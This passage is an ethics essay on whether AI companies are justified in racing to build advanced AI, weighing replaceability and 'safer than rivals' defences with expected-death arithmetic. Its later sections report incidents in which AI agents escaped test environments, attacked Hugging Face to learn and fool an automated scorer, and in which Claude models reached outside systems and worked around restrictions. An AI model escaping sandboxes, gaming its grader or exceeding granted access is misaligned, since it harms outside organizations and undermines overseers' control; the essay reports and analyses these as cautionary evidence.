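The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets two numerical goals in a policy statement. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the average nearby resident's risk of prompt death from other accidents, and operating a plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to the local risk of death from cancer. Since Americans' yearly risk of accidental death is roughly 1 in 2,000, the first goal limits the added risk to about 1 in 2 million a year. Under American and European guidance for large airliners, each kind of catastrophic failure should have a probability of no more than about 1 in a billion per flight hour.

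Arthur Compton, who ran the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, reportedly set a limit on the acceptable risk of extinction. The novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959 that Compton had told her he would have stopped the bomb if the chance of destroying the Earth had exceeded about three in a million. The physicist Hans Bethe disputed her account, so people may not have used the figure at the time.

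Amodei's range has no deadline, so it cannot be turned into a yearly rate. Hubinger's estimate of a 10 percent chance within ten years is about 1 in 95 a year if spread evenly.

| Limit | Unit | What it covers | 10% within ten years, compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (HSE) | Per year | Death of a member of the public | About 100 times higher |
| 1 in 5,000 (HSE) | Per year | Accident killing at least 50 at one site | About 50 times higher |
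| About 1 in 2 million (from the NRC goal) | Per year | Prompt death of an average person near a reactor | About 20,000 times higher |
| 1 in a billion (aviation) | Per flight hour | Each type of catastrophic failure | About 1,200 times higher per hour |
| 3 in a million (Compton, as reported) | Once | Destruction of the Earth | About 33,000 times higher |

Even spread over a century, a 10 percent risk of extinction would be about ten times HSE's limit for the public. HSE's 50-death limit is meant for accidents that kill dozens of people. If the tolerable frequency fell in proportion to the number killed, the limit for extinction would be about 1 in 830 billion a year, and nobody could ever demonstrate that a risk was that low. HSE warns against applying the 50-death limit to very different kinds of danger.

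These comparisons have a serious weakness because their figures rest on different kinds of evidence. Engineers can estimate how often valves leak or engines fail from long records and repeated tests, and then combine the results. The AI figures are degrees of belief about an event that has never happened. The ratio of Hubinger's 1 in 10 to a regulator's 1 in 10,000 therefore does not measure how much more dangerous AI is than a chemical plant. Compton's case is closer, because his colleagues had no record of burnt atmospheres either. But they could calculate from known physics how quickly a burning atmosphere would lose heat, and nobody has a comparable theory of how a superintelligence would behave.

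Calling these estimates guesses does not help the companies much. If a reactor's chief safety engineer said he had no failure data but guessed there was a 10 percent chance of a disaster that would kill everyone, no regulator would license the reactor just because the number was a guess.

### The risk of not building

Executives can reply that refusing to build AI also leaves people in danger. Britain's Health and Safety Executive makes a similar point about electricity, which carries around a 1 in a million risk of death each year but saves many more lives than it takes by powering lights, heating and life-support machines. A rule that counted only the deaths electricity causes would make people less safe.

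The same comparison is much less favorable for AI. HSE puts the ordinary risk of death at about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime. Hubinger's figure is about as large, so AI would roughly double an average person's chance of dying in any given year of the decade. Even if AI eliminated every other cause of death from the first day, the total risk during the decade would be about the same as it is without AI. The gain would have to come later, from survivors living longer. Bostrom's calculations show that this gain could be large enough to outweigh the risk. But electricity's benefits offset its risks as they arise, whereas with AI people would have to risk their lives first for a benefit that comes later.

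There is also a moral difference between failing to cure a disease and creating a new danger. An executive who delays a cure has not made anyone ill. Not everyone accepts that this distinction matters, and a patient with a year to live has good reason to resent it. Her claim should be heard along with those of the young and healthy, which is a reason to ask everyone rather than let a company decide for her. Doctors may treat an unconscious patient without consent when there is no time to wait, but executives cannot easily claim that kind of emergency, because there has been time to ask people since Amodei gave his range in 2023.

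The reply is stronger when the danger of not building comes from less careful developers. If a rival would otherwise expose everyone to a 26 percent risk and a company's participation lowers it to 25 percent, the company makes each person safer, and few would have reason to object to its taking part. People would still have reason to object to an industry that exposes them to a 25 percent risk. A company that defends itself this way also needs evidence of what its rivals would do without it, which estimates of how many diseases AI might cure don't provide.

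## Is a company excused if others would build the same AI anyway?

An executive can argue that if his company stopped, rivals would do the same work, so stopping would save almost no one. This replaceability defence is less demanding than the claim that his company makes AI safer, because he doesn't have to show that the company is better than its rivals and can admit that it is just as dangerous.

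When Amodei calls stopping AI development "infeasible", he relies on something like the argument that others would build the same AI anyway. In his testimony on openparliament.ca, Krueger summed up part of the companies' reasoning as "If we don't do it, somebody else will". He also listed other motives, including money and, for some people in the industry, a wish to see AI replace humanity.

Employees reason the same way. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Jacob Coxon thinks researchers see the hazards clearly but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He asked them whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "take this moment to call for different conditions", as quoted by Forlini (2026) in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*.

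### How much would rivals have to replace?

The replaceability calculation comes from a debate about careers. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagines a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If the next applicant would have saved nine, her taking the job saves only one more. Likewise, the harm a person adds by taking a job is only the amount beyond what the next applicant would have caused.

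Suppose a company contributes 5 percentage points to the chance of extinction, meaning that the chance would fall by that much if the company stopped and its rivals carried on exactly as before. If the rivals instead expand and replace 95 percent of the contribution, stopping removes only

5 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.25 percentage points

With 8.3 billion people alive, that is still about 21 million expected deaths, roughly the death toll of the First World War.

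| Share of the risk that rivals replace | Risk removed by stopping | Expected deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 points | 415 million |
| 50% | 2.5 points | 208 million |
| 95% | 0.25 points | 21 million |
| 99% | 0.05 points | 4.2 million |
| 99.9% | 0.005 points | 415,000 |
| 100% | None | None |

For stopping to save less than one life in expectation, rivals would have to replace all but one part in 415 million. (They could also replace more than 100 percent, if they were more reckless, but an executive who says so is claiming to be safer than they are.)

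80,000 Hours, a career advice charity that MacAskill helped to found, later retreated from the argument. Its *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) points out that replaceability shows only that a person's true impact is smaller than it looks, not how much smaller, and that half of a large harm is still a large harm. The charity apologized for presenting the idea too simply in its early days, when it sometimes used replaceability as a partial defence of harmful jobs.

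Being fairly sure that others would do the work does not excuse a company either. Suppose an executive is 90 percent confident that rivals would replace all of his company's work, and thinks that otherwise they would replace half. On average, he expects them to replace 95 percent of it, so he should still expect stopping to save 21 million lives.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, calls ignoring small chances a mistake when the stakes are very high, which is a reason not to round such a remainder down to zero. It may be sensible to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but a nuclear engineer should not ignore the same chance of killing a million. By that reasoning, even a one-in-a-million chance that stopping would remove all five percentage points is worth 415 expected lives. An equally small chance that stopping would make things worse has to be counted too.

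Others would fully replace a company that stopped only if the dangerous work continued at the same speed, with the same skill and the same lack of care. It would also have to be true that none of the company's people or chips could be put to better use, and that its decision changed nobody's mind.

### Staff, chips, money and time

An employee is easier to replace than a company. When a charity worker turns down a post, the charity hires somebody else, but no employer exists to recruit a replacement for a company like Anthropic. Even skilled workers often have no close substitute. 80,000 Hours notes that a post may stay empty because nobody suitable will accept the salary, and that organizations often find the best candidate far better than the next.

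On the other hand, Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticizes simply comparing one worker with one substitute, because replacing a worker sets off a chain of replacements. If a university lecturer takes a researcher's place at an AI company, somebody else has to do the lecturing. The chain may leave the AI work intact and end with an unfilled post in a different field, which would support the replaceability defence. If only a few people can do the AI work, the chain ends early and some of that work goes undone.

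When a whole company closes, though, its rivals can hire its staff, and they will be more eager to do so if the staff's skills are scarce. How much of the risk moves with the staff depends on why the company closed. Coxon left the industry altogether, and presumably more employees would do the same if their company shut down because of the danger than if it went bankrupt.

Unlike employees, chips go to whoever buys them. If manufacturers already sell every advanced chip they can make, any that one company stops buying will go to its competitors. But a company could stop building stronger models and keep its chips, either using them for safety research or leaving them idle. Closing down and selling everything would make it much easier for competitors to replace it. A company therefore has some control over how replaceable it is.

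If a leading AI developer gave up a profitable business out of fear, its rivals could end up with more money or less. Customers who still want an AI model would buy a rival's, and investors might see a chance to back the companies that remain. But investors might also take the developer's exit as a sign that its rivals are a worse investment than they had thought.

The delay from stopping matters most if the company is ahead. A rival that would do the same work later is only a partial replacement, because the delay gives researchers longer to make AI safe. Suppose the leader stops and the next company needs three more months to reach the same capability. If those months reduce the risk of extinction from 25 percent to 24.75 percent, they save about 21 million lives in expectation. Even if AI would have prevented every death in that time, waiting would lose at most 15 million lives. The delay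 could also be longer than the original gap between the companies, because a leader speeds up the whole field, as Amodei concedes. But if the company is in third place, stopping may not delay the most dangerous models at all.

### The chemist who is offered the job

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagines George, a chemist who has just finished his doctorate. George is in poor health, has small children and can't find work. An older chemist offers to get him a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who has no such objection and would pursue the research more zealously.

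Utilitarians, who judge acts by how much they add to everyone's welfare, would say that George should obviously accept the job. Williams thinks this is far from obvious. Their reasoning leaves out the idea that each person is "specially responsible for what he does", rather than for what other people do. If George must take any job that would otherwise go to someone worse, what he does with his life will depend on other people's bad intentions.

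Williams's companion case challenges that idea more strongly. Jim, a botanist, walks into a village square where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim shoots one. MacAskill quotes Williams as supposing that the utilitarian is probably right here, though not for the utilitarian's reasons alone. But Williams also says that if Jim refused and the captain claimed this left him no alternative, the captain would be lying. Similarly, a company that stops doesn't force its rivals to continue. They decide that themselves, just as the company does if it carries on.

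An executive whose only defence is that others would build the same AI has a weaker case than George or Jim. George would slow the weapons research down, and Jim would save nineteen people. If rivals would do exactly what the company does, the company makes nobody better off by staying. The defence shows at most that leaving would be useless, which is no reason to continue.

He can't cite the benefits of AI as that reason, because rivals who would create the same dangers would also deliver the same cures. A company can count both the risks and the benefits as its own, or neither. It does have to take part to get the profit, but a desire to be rich is a poor reason for taking part in something that might kill everyone, and a wealthy executive can't say, as George can, that he needs to feed his family.

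MacAskill's own argument always includes some additional benefit. He defends taking a high-paying but controversial job in order to give the money away. If someone else would have worked for an oil company and caused the same emissions, nobody is worse off, and the people who receive the donations gain. His historical example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the proceeds to save 1,200 Jews.

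But MacAskill doesn't extend the argument to careers he calls "reprehensible", such as working as a hit man or a concentration camp guard. 80,000 Hours similarly notes that even if a hit man is about to shoot someone, most moral theories that don't judge acts purely by their results forbid you to shoot the victim first. AI development differs because it's legal and its developers don't intend the harm. MacAskill allows that unintended harm can be acceptable when a much greater good comes with it, but if others would build the same AI anyway, the company can't point to such a good.

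MacAskill also grants that George may have a strong reason of integrity to refuse, but thinks the reason disappears if the objection to the job rests on a mistake. A climate campaigner may hate working for an oil company, but if taking the job would reduce emissions, her deeper commitment is a reason to take it. An AI executive could similarly say that he cares about human survival, and that keeping away from AI companies would be mere squeamishness. The executive would then have to show that staying makes survival more likely.

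The philosopher Jonathan Glover is suspicious of people who refuse in order to keep their hands clean. *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (Glover 1975) discusses what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist: evil may come into the world, but not through me. Glover objects that other people may suffer for this purity. In Jim's case they would, because nineteen more captives would die. But when replacement is complete, refusing leaves other people no worse off, so Glover's objection is weakest where the replaceability defence is strongest.

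### When a refusal is public

Glover's own example is a scientist much like George. Glover thinks consequences should decide the matter, so he can't simply forbid the work, but he notes that the same excuse would cover a gas chamber attendant, since somebody will always take the job. He answers that people who use the excuse usually leave out the side effects of refusing. A scientist who turns the job down can look for more useful research, makes weapons work a little less respectable among his colleagues, and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite.

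Glover admits that these effects may be too small to matter for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects, but they would be much larger for someone as famous as the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Williams, too, sets aside the example George might set for others, partly because George's position isn't public enough. The head of a leading AI company does have a public position.

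Anthropic could presumably replace Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, but the influence of his public warning depended little on how well his successor did the job. If a leading laboratory closed for the same reason, it would be harder to ignore.

Attention may not lead to anything useful, however. Forlini complains that Coxon named no project to shut down and proposed no legislation. She quotes the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who feared that such general warnings would produce "terrible policy". If a leading company withdrew, it could also frighten a government into funding a replacement, or encourage rivals to rush to take its place.

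Glover calls effects that feed on themselves "spirals". For example, when people sell a currency, others lose confidence and sell too. If a few investors left AI because one company had stopped, others might follow, and rivals would then find it harder to expand. But Glover warns that it's very hard to tell where a spiral will begin or how fast it will go, so an executive can't assume either that stopping would start one or that it wouldn't.

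Governments could also make it harder for rivals to build what one company gives up. The Next Web reports that in June 2026 the White House used its national security authority to force two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline worldwide. Cutting off the supply of chips, as Krueger proposes, would hold back rivals too. So "somebody else will" describes what rivals do under present rules, which governments can change.

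### Harm that companies do together

Some harms come from many people whose separate contributions seem trivial. In Glover's example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch. The next week, because they have qualms, each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the village's hundred bowls, which hold a hundred beans each. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the total harm, rather than none.

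This answers a company that says its contribution is too small to matter, but not one that says others would replace it. A bandit who stays at home saves each villager a bean only if no other bandit takes his place.

One of Parfit's cases fits replaceability better. X tricks a man into drinking poison that will soon kill him painfully, and Y then kills him painlessly before the poison takes effect. Y leaves the man no worse off, because he was about to die anyway, but Parfit thinks both X and Y act wrongly. They harm him together, because he would have lived if both had acted differently. Parfit holds responsible the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. If each of five AI companies would cause a catastrophe even without the others, that group contains all five, so no company is excused because the other four would have caused it anyway.

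Parfit then changes the story so that Y can save another person's life, but only by an act that also kills the poisoned man at once. In this version Y ought to act, since the victim loses nothing and someone else gains a great deal. That gives some support to a company that does good its rivals wouldn't do. But nobody can save the poisoned man, whereas somebody may still stop the rival companies from building superintelligence.

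A company that excuses its conduct by pointing to what rivals will do can help cause them to do it. Bradley and Saad (2025) make this objection to a similar argument in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*. They imagine a company called OpenMind that creates Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain who is probably conscious, and mistreats her while making her safe. OpenMind might say that if it took the time to treat her well, less ethical competitors would win the market. Bradley and Saad call this reasoning "perversely self-fulfilling". If every company acts on it, together they create the competition that each uses as its excuse.

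The objection was made about the mistreatment of AI systems, but it applies equally to the risk of extinction. Suppose five companies each contribute 5 percentage points to a total risk of 25 percent, and that if any one stopped, the others would replace 95 percent of its share. Each executive can truthfully say that if his company stopped, the total risk would fall by only 0.25 points. Those five reductions add up to 1.25 points, but if all five companies stopped, the risk would fall by the full 25 points.

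The reply is that even if the companies are acting wrongly together, it doesn't follow that any one of them would help by leaving. Bradley and Saad concede that their objection may not be decisive, because the ethics of technological races are difficult. Glover makes the related point that a country that asked "what if everyone did that?" during a nuclear standoff might decide to disarm, and its enemies might then destroy it. If rivals will continue, the fact that they ought to stop doesn't make one company's withdrawal any more useful.

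I think of the reply as correct about withdrawal, but a company has other options.

Parfit says that someone who has done the best he can, given what others do, may still have failed to do what he ought. He should have asked whether he belongs to a group that could have done better together, and if he could have persuaded the group to do so, he should have. Bradley and Saad add that a company at the front of a race has a special duty not to intensify it.

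The excuse can also be self-defeating. If there are only two companies, and each builds AI only because the other does, either could end the race by stopping, so neither can say that its stopping would change nothing. If there are five, and each would stop only if the other four did, one company's stopping might not lead any other to stop, and they would need some kind of agreement.

### What the defence can excuse

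Replaceability can excuse a company for continuing if it has good evidence that rivals would do nearly all of the same work, just as soon and no more safely. The company also needs a reason to stay that still holds if rivals would replace it, and it must have made a serious effort to change what the whole group of companies does. The excuse covers only the risk that rivals would have created anyway. In the example with 95 percent replacement, the company still has to justify 21 million expected deaths.

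The argument that others would build the same AI anyway can't excuse lobbying against rules that would bind every company, because blocking those rules leaves the others free to build it. In the example, a rule that governments enforced on all five companies could remove up to 25 percentage points of risk, or about 2.1 billion expected deaths, while one company's withdrawal removes a quarter of a point. An executive may have other grounds for opposing a particular rule, such as that it would leave foreign rivals free to continue.

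An executive whose company lobbies against a rule might answer that other companies would do so anyway. That may be true, but legislators have more reason to take an objection seriously when it comes from a company that has warned of catastrophe, so a rival that has always dismissed the danger could not easily replace its testimony.

The excuse also doesn't cover speeding up the race. If a company releases a dangerous model six months before any rival could have built it, nobody else would have created the risk during those months. The same goes for discoveries that help competitors catch up and spending that pushes them to spend more. A company also contradicts itself if it tells investors that no rival can do what it does, but tells the public that any rival would have done the same.

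## Is a company justified if it is safer than its rivals?

An executive who pleads replaceability claims that stopping would change almost nothing. One who uses the comparative safety defence makes the stronger claim that stopping would make things worse, because less careful people would then build the same dangerous technology. If so, the company saves lives in expectation by continuing, which is a reason to stay that replaceability doesn't provide. But a company that is wrong about this may be endangering everyone while believing that it protects them.

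The belief is common in the industry. Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who backed Coxon's warning in September 2026, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

### The race to the top

Amodei calls his version of the defence the "race to the top". In November 2026, he explained how it is meant to work. Anthropic develops and publishes technical methods for making models safe, so that other companies can use them. Its responsible practices attract talented people, and rivals copy those practices to compete for recruits. Anthropic also publishes detailed analyses of the risks, which help the public oversee the industry. Amodei argues that all this makes the total risk from AI lower than it would be if Anthropic did not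 exist.

In the recruiting step, he asks candidates who join because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the method, but he points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite whatever they think it wants to hear, and so mislead its rivals about what recruits value.

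Amodei denies that the race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, described Anthropic's thinking in almost exactly those terms, saying that its staff were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. Amodei also admits a tension in his plan, since the leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but its lead speeds up the whole field.

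For the defence to justify a company's work, four things need to be true:

1. The company is in fact safer than its rivals.
2. It removes more risk than it adds by speeding up the field.
3. It will stop if either of these ceases to be true.
4. People outside the company can check.

A company could lower the total risk without meeting the last condition. But nearly everyone who runs a company thinks it is well run, and people whose lives are at stake need better evidence than its leaders' own opinion.

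### The price of arriving sooner

Suppose a company's safety work lowers the chance of extinction by 1 percentage point. Its presence also brings dangerous AI six months sooner, and each lost month adds 0.2 points because researchers have less time to prepare. The net change is

6 × 0.2 − 1 = +0.2 percentage points

Even if the company is safer than all its rivals, it adds about 17 million expected deaths. It would have no net effect on expected deaths if it brought dangerous AI forward by five months, and it would save 17 million lives in expectation if it brought it forward by four.

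If AI arrived earlier, it would also bring cures sooner. About 60 million people die each year, so arriving six months earlier could save at most 30 million lives. To save more than 17 million, AI would have to prevent over half of all deaths from the day it arrived. A company that relies on this argument has also switched to a different defence, that the benefits justify an added risk.

The result depends heavily on how much a month of extra time reduces the risk, and Amodei thinks extra time now is very valuable. The table assumes that the risk is 25 percent, that two extra years would remove some fraction of it at an even rate, and that the company's safety work still lowers it by 1 percentage point.

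| Effect of two extra years | Cost of arriving six months sooner | Net change in expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Removes a tenth of the risk | 0.6 points | 31 million fewer |
| Removes a fifth of the risk | 1.25 points | 21 million more |
| Removes half of the risk | 3.1 points | 176 million more |

The more valuable Amodei believes time is, the more good Anthropic has to do to make up for any time it makes the world lose.

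His answer about the past is that the models of 2023 were too weak to be worth slowing down for. If Anthropic sped up the field then, it may have brought forward both the first models worth studying and the first dangerous ones, leaving the time between them unchanged. Speeding up now would shorten that time, so a good record up to 2025 is weak evidence about 2026.

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, at Anthropic as well as elsewhere, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. According to Nolan, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter in July to ask for tools to slow automated AI development. OpenAI nevertheless began training a much more powerful model on 28 August. These facts show that Anthropic's example had not produced a cautious industry, though they don't show how much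 of the acceleration Anthropic caused.

Amodei concedes in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz emphasizes this point. He thinks that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, and that its idea of the top is "still woefully inadequate". Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company in second place kept four fifths of its influence on safety and brought dangerous AI forward by only one month. Its influence would lower the risk by 0.8 percentage points and the earlier arrival would raise it by 0.2, saving about 50 million lives in expectation. The same company in the lead would cause 17 million deaths in expectation. A company that fell behind might lose the staff and customers who give it influence. Still, even if the world is better off with Anthropic, it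 doesn't follow that Anthropic should try to lead.

### Have rivals followed Anthropic's example?

Amodei's best case that Anthropic has influenced its rivals is its responsible scaling policy, a set of rules that requires stricter precautions as models become more dangerous. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a 2025 conversation at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, he said that Anthropic was the first to publish such a policy and that other companies did so within months. He also said that shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Anthropic held back its first Claude model for roughly six months, partly because it did not want to start a race. He added that Anthropic sometimes follows its rivals' good ideas.

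His account of the policies has some support, because a practice that Anthropic began did spread to other companies. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reproduces a letter that Senator Bernie Sanders wrote in August 2026 to three company heads about their past promises. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures, and by 2025 Meta and OpenAI had promised to stop development at a critical level of risk.

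Anthropic may not deserve all the credit, though. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, rates the companies' safety practices in its *AI Safety Index*. In the July 2026 edition, the institute noted that companies had published fuller safety policies as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe.

The promises have also weakened. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all diluted or dropped pledges to pause, which the institute's reviewers called "moving the goalposts". Some of the companies now make their restraint depend on what competitors do. If companies copy the leader's good practices, they can also copy its bad ones. The ratings do not show which companies followed which, but the institute's top recommendation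 to Anthropic was to restore its earlier commitment.

### What the ratings show

Anthropic came first in the institute's ratings in both years. A C is worth 2 points and a B is worth 3. The 2025 scores come from Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The last column gives the 2026 grade for existential safety, meaning a company's preparation for catastrophic loss of control.

| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 | Change | Existential safety |
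|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | +0.02 | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | +0.18 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | +0.25 | D |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | +0.26 | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 0.62 | 0.88 | +0.26 | F |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | −0.58 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | +0.10 | F |

This is good evidence that Anthropic's overall practices are better than its rivals'. It led in five of six areas, and OpenAI led in the sixth, risk assessment. The reviewers also complained that reassuring messages from the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI didn't match their companies' conduct, but they didn't say this about Anthropic.

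The changes between the two years partly fit a race to the top. Most rivals improved, and Anthropic's lead over OpenAI shrank from 0.54 to 0.38 points. But Anthropic hardly improved, and xAI got much worse. The institute also changed the indicators between editions, so small changes in score may mean nothing.

Anthropic and OpenAI both received a D+ in existential safety, the area that matters most for an executive who talks about civilizational catastrophe. The December 2025 edition had also given every company a D or an F in that area. Fortune (2025) quoted the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that the companies lacked a plan for managing superintelligence safely.

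Axios points out that several of the reviewers are worried advocates, who may be grading harshly. Harsh reviewers can still rank the companies correctly, so this casts more doubt on the low grades than on the order. A more serious limitation is that the reviewers only used evidence up to 3 June 2026, before the summer's security incidents.

Coxon's verdict was "Neither company is acting responsibly." His opinion deserves weight because he had seen both OpenAI and Anthropic from the inside, but it does not contradict the ratings. He was judging the companies against what the danger requires, and a company can fall short of that standard while being safer than its rivals. He also said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's staff understood the risks well. His criticism is more relevant to acceleration, because he thought Anthropic's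 confidence in its own care keeps it racing.

### What the Hugging Face incident says about the difference

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, on very hard cybersecurity problems. The agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation nonprofit METR and Redwood Research later investigated at OpenAI's request and found that 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the agents already had a way to produce answers without properly solving the problems, and that they attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

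OpenAI took about a week to notice its agents' involvement. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the intruders had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that the intruders were its own agents.

Amodei writes that every company should act as if the incident had happened to it, because similar but less severe ones have occurred across the industry. To his credit, he does not present the incident as proof that the world needs a more careful company.

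Nine days after OpenAI came forward, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In the report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic encouraged other laboratories to search their own records. Its own first search had missed some records, and in August, staff gathering material for METR found a fourth case, which had gone unnoticed since January (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

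Anthropic published two more reports in October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions to reach data. Some of the sites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In 9 of 43 runs, the model Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations. The testers had switched off its cybersecurity safeguards and deliberately given it internet access.

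The companies' cases do differ. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to get out and hide what they had done. In Anthropic's first four cases, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The companies also treated their investigators differently. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, although the activity leading up to the breach began in May. Anthropic agreed to let METR see records from outside the period of its incidents and question its employees.

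The number of incidents each company reports is a poor guide to which is safer, because a company that searches less will find fewer. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million records. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. A fair comparison would need the same outsiders to run the same tests on every company's models.

To justify taking part, Anthropic would have to be safer than its rivals by enough to offset the risk it adds. Suppose that whoever builds superintelligence first settles the outcome, and that the risk is 25 percent if a rival does. Suppose also that taking part gives Anthropic a 30 percent chance of being first but adds 1.2 points of risk by speeding up development. Its participation then avoids raising the overall risk only if the risk from its own superintelligence is 21 percent or less, at least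 4 points below a rival's, since 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. The ratings and incident reports cannot establish such a difference, because nobody knows how either company's methods would work on a superintelligence. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for that problem makes the claim even harder to support.

Amodei could reply that Anthropic doesn't need to win, because rivals become safer by copying it. If copying removed a twentieth of a 25 percent risk, the risk would fall by 1.25 percentage points, enough to offset the risk added by acceleration in this example. But the more fully rivals copy Anthropic, the less it matters which company builds superintelligence first, and the weaker Anthropic's reason for staying ahead.

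### What outsiders can check

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess and that METR will publish its results. This arrangement is much better than asking the public to trust a company's account of itself, and Anthropic adopted it before any law required it. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also drew on access to internal models at Google, Meta and OpenAI, so Anthropic is not the only company to give METR access.

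The arrangement has already produced disagreement, which is a good sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, shows how hard checking can be. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If that was the reason, the decision makes sense, since a company worried about acceleration should not publish ways to go faster. But without that evidence, readers cannot judge for themselves how much Anthropic is accelerating. They have to rely on METR, which reported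 that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to interpret much of the evidence.

Even with complete access to Anthropic's models, METR could not establish whether the defence succeeds, because it can't observe what OpenAI or Google would have done if Anthropic did not exist.

The condition about stopping is weaker still. Amodei's promise to stop doesn't cover the case in which safe AI is possible but Anthropic is making a catastrophe more likely. His decision in November to delay the next model suggests that Anthropic can slow down when it chooses. It is harder to be confident that the company would close if it concluded that it was doing more harm than good, particularly since its planned share listing could value it at nearly $2 trillion, according to Nolan.

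### They can't all be the safest

OpenAI also began with a promise to take special care. Amodei said in 2025 that it "was founded with some claims" about building the technology in the right way, but he and his colleagues came to think its leaders weren't taking those claims seriously. They left at the end of 2020, when OpenAI was five years old, and started Anthropic. Musk, who had helped found OpenAI, later started xAI and also presented it as a safer alternative. By June 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

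Several companies can each be safer than the average of their rivals, though at most one can be the safest. Three out of four companies could be right to claim they are safer than that average if the fourth is unsafe enough. One very careless company therefore lets nearly all the others use this defence, including those that are only slightly less careless.

The history should still lower an executive's confidence in his own case. Founders who sincerely believed they would be more careful have been wrong before, and each new company meant to correct the last one has added another competitor. Outsiders rank Anthropic first for safety, which is better evidence than its founders' sincerity. But Anthropic is now older than OpenAI was when Amodei lost faith in its leadership, and it faces the same commercial pressure.

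Amodei described the years since he left OpenAI as almost "a side-by-side experiment" between two ways of building AI. It is a poor test of whether being safer than its rivals justifies a company, because OpenAI and Anthropic constantly influence each other and we can't compare them with a world that has neither.

Executives sometimes compare their companies with foreign governments instead of with rival companies. Amodei says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. That may be a good reason for democracies to have a capable AI industry, but it supports OpenAI, Google and Anthropic equally, so it isn't a reason for Anthropic to get ahead of the other two.

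### What a lesser evil still owes

Suppose Anthropic meets every condition, and that the risk is 25 percent with it and 26 percent without it. Continuing is then the lesser evil, but a justified act can still leave a debt to the person it harms. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a backpacker caught in a blizzard who breaks into a stranger's cabin and burns the furniture to keep warm. The backpacker does nothing wrong, but he still owes the owner for the damage.

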